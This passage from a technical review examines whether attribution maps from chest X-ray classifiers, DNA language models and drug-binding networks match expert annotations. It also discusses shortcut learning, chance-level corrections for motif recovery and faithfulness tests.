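In three of the four cases, AUC and hit rate moved in opposite directions. The hospitals had different mixes of findings, and the radiologists drew outlines at Stanford but boxes elsewhere, so this doesn't show that better generalisation makes maps less accurate. The higher AUC in Hanoi probably reflects more reliable labels. But a hospital that checked only the AUC on its own patients would have learned little about whether the maps still marked the right places.

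Some systems both generalise well and produce heatmaps that match expert annotations. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) describes a Thai system whose performance remained high across 13 hospitals. On a separate set of 4,549 annotated cases, its heatmaps located 77.9% of lesions with an IoU of at least 0.5, which requires the marked region to be no more than twice the size of the lesion. They averaged 0.58 false positives per image. Only a comparison with a version that generalises worse could show whether the system's generalisation is related to how well its heatmaps match the annotations.

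Such comparisons also need several training runs of each kind of network. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports that both accuracy and overlap with experts' markings varied substantially over five runs that differed only in their random starting weights. With only one run of each kind, a difference caused by the starting weights could look like an effect of better generalisation.

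### Maps as warnings of wrong predictions

Doctors could use attribution maps to catch errors if wrong predictions tended to have implausible maps. *LENS*, a network for mammograms, seems to show this pattern. On 193 mammograms with marked lesions, its map peaked inside the box a radiologist had drawn around the lesion in 86.5% of the images it classified correctly and 36.5% of those it got wrong. This check requires someone to have already located the lesion, and a doctor who knows where it is has less need of a warning.

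*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested a warning that needs no box. For each map, it calculates

enrichment = (share of the map's total inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total, enrichment is 1.5. The next table compares how well enrichment and the network's confidence separated DenseNet-121's true positives from its false positives. Confidence is the distance between the network's output and the decision threshold. The scores are AUCs, so guessing gives 0.5.

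| Hospital | Enrichment | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Enrichment was useless for detecting errors at two of the three sites and worse than confidence at all three. Among predictions made with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the NIH but more often right in Hanoi. An error detector that combined confidence and enrichment, tuned at the NIH, therefore did worse in Hanoi than one that used confidence alone.

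In Hanoi, 56.6% of the network's positive predictions were false. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42.1%, and keeping only the half with higher enrichment reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment raised the share of false predictions from 63.6% to 64.8%. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* that people who check X-ray systems before hospitals adopt them can mistake a plausible heatmap for a correct prediction.

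A map can agree better with radiologists because it includes information that the classifier does not use. Qiu multiplied a map from an X-ray classifier by a map of how unusual each patch looked compared with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays. The second map came from a separate network trained without diagnoses. On its own, it located findings about as accurately as class activation mapping. In an exploratory comparison, the combined map overlapped better with radiologists' markings than class activation mapping or Grad-CAM did. But when Qiu covered patches of the X-rays and measured the effect on the classifier's output, the combined map was the least faithful of the three.

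### Genomics papers that show a few good examples

Biologists often check a DNA model by seeing whether its attribution maps highlight known motifs. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, surveyed this practice by using a language model to extract details from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. They compared 100 of the results with a person's reading and found 98% agreement.

In 86% of the papers, the researchers used only one interpretation method. Nearly half of the papers relied on judging the results by eye, and only 2.81% included laboratory experiments to test them. Most presented one to three examples that matched known biology, typically without mentioning how many others the researchers had examined or whether any had failed.

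A few successes are weak evidence without those numbers. If a method finds the motif in only 10% of sequences, a researcher who looks through 30 maps will find about three good ones to publish.

### Five proteins and three DNA models

Zhou and colleagues then ran their own audit on five human DNA-binding proteins. They chose CTCF and MAX as easy cases with clear motifs, and GATA1 because its motif is short. They chose SP1 and TBP because both bind in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, which a model could recognise without finding the motif.

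One study trained three large DNA models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3, to predict whether particular proteins bind to a given sequence. All three had already learned general patterns from large amounts of DNA. A database of binding sites supplied the motif positions in more than 88,000 sequences.

The audit covered five attribution methods: integrated gradients, LIME, in silico mutagenesis, DeepLIFT (which compares a network's internal values with those for a reference input) and the categorical Jacobian (which measures how changing one letter affects the model's predictions for the others). The methods often disagreed. The highest average rank correlation between any two was 0.373. Zhou and colleagues also compared the 20 highest-scoring letters from each method. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed most, with an intersection over union (shared letters divided by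 all letters in either set) of 0.494. This means they shared about 13 of their 20 letters, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as agreement on fewer than half.

How well a map finds the motif is measured by taking the motif-length stretch of DNA with the highest total score and calculating how much of the motif it covers. This table shows the results for Nucleotide Transformer v3, the most accurate of the three models.

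| Protein | Accuracy | Typical share of the motif found |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 95.0% | Above 0.5 |
| GATA1 | 94.1% | 0.2–0.4 |
| MAX | 88.5% | 0.2–0.4 |
| SP1 | 87.2% | Close to 0 |
| TBP | 85.3% | Close to 0 |

The model was almost as accurate for SP1 as for MAX, but its maps rarely highlighted the SP1 motif. Zhou and colleagues conclude that accuracy and explanation quality are independent. The table doesn't fully support this, because the proteins with the lowest accuracy also have the worst maps. Each protein is also a different task, so the table can't show whether a more accurate model of the same protein's binding would have better maps.

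### The chance level for finding a motif

Part of a motif can fall inside the highlighted stretch by luck. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, calculated how often this happens and reanalysed the five proteins. If a motif of length L can start anywhere in a sequence of N letters, an uninformative map will find on average this share of it:

chance level = L / (N − L + 1)

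The denominator is the number of positions where the motif can start, and the numerator is the sum of the overlaps at those positions. If L is 3, for example, five starting positions overlap the highlighted stretch, by 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to 3. For CTCF, L is 19 and N is 512, so the chance level is 19/494, or 0.0385. For MAX, whose motif has ten letters, it is 0.0199. Across 268 proteins, the chance level ranged from 0.0118 to 0.0427.

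The true chance level is somewhat higher, because researchers usually centre each sequence on the place where binding was strongest, so the motif tends to be near the middle. Photographs have a similar centre bias. Han and Kim estimated the chance level from the actual motif positions and applied the usual correction. For CTCF, this gives (0.586 − 0.0697) / (1 − 0.0697) = 0.555.

| Protein | Motif length | Share of motif found | Chance level from actual positions | Corrected score |
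|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 19 | 0.586 | 0.0697 | +0.555 |
| GATA1 | 11 | 0.502 | 0.0443 | +0.479 |
| MAX | 10 | 0.339 | 0.0364 | +0.314 |
| TBP | 15 | 0.013 | 0.0531 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | 15 | 0.009 | 0.0478 | −0.041 |

For TBP and SP1, the maps did no better than a map that ignored the sequence. Yet DNABERT-2 and HyenaDNA both predicted binding well for all five proteins, with scores of at least 0.90 on what Han and Kim call accuracy. DNABERT-2 scored 0.954 for MAX and 0.951 for SP1, although the maps showed MAX's motif but not SP1's.

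They argue that correcting for chance overturns the earlier classification, in which CTCF and MAX were easy, GATA1 was difficult, and SP1 and TBP were failures. But GATA1 already ranks second in the uncorrected column, so the correction did not move it there. The correction does show that the scores for SP1 and TBP contain no sign of the motif.

Han and Kim contradict themselves about the source of these values, which they mostly describe as measurements on their own models but elsewhere as readings from a published plot. Their repeated training runs support the same conclusion, with average corrected scores of 0.568 for CTCF, 0.409 for GATA1, 0.293 for MAX and about −0.01 for both SP1 and TBP.

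Across five repeated runs that differed only in their random seed, the corrected score for GATA1 maps also ranged widely, from 0.271 to 0.491, while the validation AUC stayed within 0.004. The models with the best and worst maps predicted GATA1 binding almost equally well, so nobody could have used their predictions to tell which had the better maps.

### Predicting binding without the motif

The maps for SP1 and TBP may have missed the motif because the models did not use it. To test whether the task required the motif, Han and Kim trained a simple classifier that counts short DNA words and ignores where they occur. They also gave the main model random sequences, which should not look like binding sites.

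| Protein | Main model's lead over word counts (AUC) | Average output for real binding sites | Average output for random DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.319 | 0.797 | 0.303 |
| GATA1 | 0.240 | 0.950 | 0.718 |
| MAX | 0.202 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| TBP | 0.095 | 0.745 | 0.983 |
| SP1 | 0.094 | 0.917 | 0.946 |

For the transcription factors TBP and SP1, counting short DNA subsequences predicted binding nearly as well as a large DNA model did, and the model gave higher scores to random DNA than to real binding sites. The model therefore did not need the binding motif to predict binding. In a typical SP1 sequence, the nucleotide with the highest attribution score was at position 5, while the motif was at position 244.

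A likely explanation is that both proteins bind near the starts of genes, in regions where the letter C is often followed by G. This pair is rare in most human DNA, but in random DNA it occurs at about one position in 16, so random DNA resembles these regions. The total amount of G and C did little to distinguish sequences with binding sites from those without, because Han and Kim had matched it between the two groups. A classifier that used only this total had an AUC of at most 0.569.

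The evidence is less clear for MAX. The model rated random DNA almost as highly as MAX's real binding sites, yet its attribution maps still highlighted the motif fairly often. The model may use both the motif and the sequence's general composition.

If a model relies on composition, its evidence is spread over the whole sequence, which could explain why Zhou and colleagues found that masking the highest-scoring letters hardly changed the predictions for SP1 and TBP. They took this to mean that the attribution methods had failed to identify what the model was using. In the reanalysis, however, masking high-scoring letters lowered the predictions for both more than masking random letters, so those maps contained some information about the model despite missing the motif.

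For CTCF, the same faithfulness test gave a misleading result. Masking the highest-scoring letters had no more effect than masking random ones, although the map usually highlighted the motif. The test is valid only if the model predicts no binding once every letter is masked, but the CTCF model still gave a fully masked sequence a score of 0.596, above the threshold for predicting binding. Its score was also higher with a quarter of the letters masked than with none masked, so the mask itself evidently pushed the model towards predicting binding.

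### Binding predictions with and without near copies

Drug researchers have tested more directly whether removing a shortcut improves attribution maps. *A Small Step Toward Generalizability* (Scantlebury, Vost and colleagues, 2023) presents PointVS, a graph neural network that predicts how strongly a small molecule binds to a protein. Its input is the type and position of every atom in the molecule and the nearby part of the protein. The network gives each connection between two atoms an attention score from 0 to 1, and these scores serve as the attribution map.

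A model can do this task by remembering how strongly similar protein-molecule pairs bind, without learning what holds them together. This is easy on a widely used benchmark, because 273 of its 285 proteins also appear in the usual training data. Scantlebury and colleagues therefore removed every training example whose protein or molecule closely resembled one in the benchmark, which cut the training set from 19,157 examples to 14,555.

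They then compared the biased and debiased models directly. For each, they took the protein atoms with the highest attention scores and calculated the rank correlation between those scores and how close the atoms were to the molecule. Atoms close together are more likely to form a bond.

| Training data | Correlation of predictions with measured binding | Map score, top five atoms | Map score, top ten atoms |
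|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 0.805 | 0.534 | 0.583 |
| Near copies removed | 0.754 | 0.719 | 0.788 |

The debiased model had clearly better maps but made less accurate predictions. The biased model's higher score came largely from the near copies and not from its larger training set, because removing the same number of examples at random, as debiasing did selectively, left the correlation at 0.803. Choosing between the models by benchmark accuracy would have meant picking the one with worse maps.

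This is good evidence that a shortcut can raise test accuracy while making attribution maps worse. It is weaker evidence that better generalisation improves the maps, because Scantlebury and colleagues did not show that the debiased model predicts better for new proteins. They removed only training examples that resembled the benchmark, so the remaining data may have been as repetitive as before. The debiased model may have better maps on the benchmark only because it had no near copies of those structures to memorise.

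Distance is also an imperfect measure of an atom's importance to binding, because an atom close to the molecule may contribute little. PointVS receives the positions of all the atoms as input, so it would score well simply by giving shorter connections more attention. Testing an untrained version of the network would show how much of the correlation comes from its design.

Scantlebury and colleagues also compared PointVS with two other models, gnina and InteractionGraphNet, on 20 structures. The correlations for the top ten atoms were 0.788 for PointVS, 0.093 for gnina and −0.071 for InteractionGraphNet. They cite earlier work in which the correlation between InteractionGraphNet's predictions and measured binding fell from 0.80 to 0.47 when similar binding sites could not appear in both training and test data. InteractionGraphNet therefore generalised poorly and also had poor maps. But gnina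 and InteractionGraphNet have no usable attention scores, so their maps came from deleting atoms or connections one at a time. PointVS also did worse with those methods, so the attribution method accounts for some of the difference.

The maps also had some practical value. For three coronavirus proteins, Scantlebury and colleagues used them to choose which protein atoms a new molecule should reach, and a generative model then designed the molecules. Molecules designed to reach PointVS's five highest-ranked atoms scored better than those based on the top five sites from an established tool. The scores came from a docking program, which estimates binding by computer, rather than from laboratory tests.

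### Drug atoms that touch the protein

Mahindran, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*, gave their networks less information. One part of each network processed the drug and another the protein, and neither received information about how the two fit together. The team trained separate networks on two large families of drug targets, kinases and G-protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs).

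The researchers applied four gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients and Guided Backprop, and called an atom important if all four ranked it in the top half of the drug's atoms. They then used 759 measured structures for kinases and 161 for GPCRs to check how close these atoms were to the protein. Distances are in ångströms (Å), and one ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.

| Drug atoms within | Share marked as important, kinases | Share marked as important, GPCRs |
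|---|---|---|
| 2 Å of the protein | 76% | 33% |
| 3 Å | 15% | 15% |
| 4 Å | 13% | 11% |

Mahindran and colleagues conclude that the methods preferentially highlight atoms in direct contact with the protein. The figures at 2 Å support this, but they probably describe few atoms, because two non-hydrogen atoms that share a hydrogen bond are usually about 3 Å apart. Mahindran and colleagues give 4 Å as the accepted limit for direct contact.

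At 3 and 4 Å, the shares may be no higher than for the drug as a whole. The average IoU between the four methods' sets of atoms was 0.15 for kinases and 0.16 for GPCRs. The atoms that at least one method selected cannot outnumber the drug's atoms, so the atoms that all four selected make up at most about 15% or 16% of an average drug. A share of 15% within 3 Å is therefore not clearly higher than if the same number of atoms were chosen at random.

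The four methods agreed more than chance would predict. Four random halves of a molecule would share 1/16 of its atoms and together leave out another 1/16, which gives an IoU of 1/15, or 0.067. Mahindran and colleagues also found that the important atoms tended to be at the edge of the drug. Atoms there are often closer to the protein, so a map that always marked the outer atoms would be a useful control.

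The study explains only the best of six architectures for each protein family, so it does not test whether better generalisation improves the maps. The models it explains also generalised poorly. For kinases, the correlation between predicted and measured binding was 0.870 on a random split but 0.488 for drugs with unfamiliar core structures. For GPCRs, it fell from 0.824 on a random split to 0.373 for unfamiliar proteins. Mahindran and colleagues acknowledge that a random split leaks information between training and test data, and expect models that generalise better to give meaningful maps too.

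### Whether the task requires the concept

High accuracy is weak evidence that a model's attribution map will match an expert's concept if the model can do the task without that concept. For the transcription factors SP1 and TBP, counting words was almost enough to predict binding, and the maps did not highlight the binding motif. For CTCF, where word counts did much worse, the maps usually highlighted it. The model's lead over word counts separated factors whose motifs were highlighted from those whose motifs were not more clearly than its accuracy did. DNABERT-2's accuracy differed by 0.003 between MAX and SP1, while its lead over word counts differed by 0.108.

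Before computing attribution maps, researchers can test whether a model needs the information an expert would use by shuffling a DNA sequence, hiding the relevant part of an X-ray, or leaving the protein out of a binding model's input. Networks trained on whole chest X-rays still performed well when Sourget and colleagues hid the clinically relevant region. Scantlebury and colleagues cite several studies in which models distinguished binding from non-binding molecules using only the molecules' features. In such cases, even a map that is perfectly faithful to the model may highlight something other than what an expert would mark.

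A match between an attribution map and an expert's marking is more convincing in some fields than others. A motif covers only about 2–4% of a 512-letter sequence, so a map is unlikely to highlight it by chance. In an X-ray, the heart is always in about the same place, and traces of the scanner can be present inside the diseased area, so a map can match the marking even if the model isn't using signs of disease. Most atoms of a bound drug are near the protein, so many different maps would highlight atoms that touch the protein.

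Better datasets would make accuracy more informative. Han and Kim call for DNA benchmarks in which a model cannot tell binding sites from other sequences without using the motif. Sundar and Colwell's decoy molecules served the same purpose for drug binding, and the models' attribution maps improved. An equivalent for X-rays would be to compare patients with and without pneumonia who were imaged at the same hospital on the same scanner.
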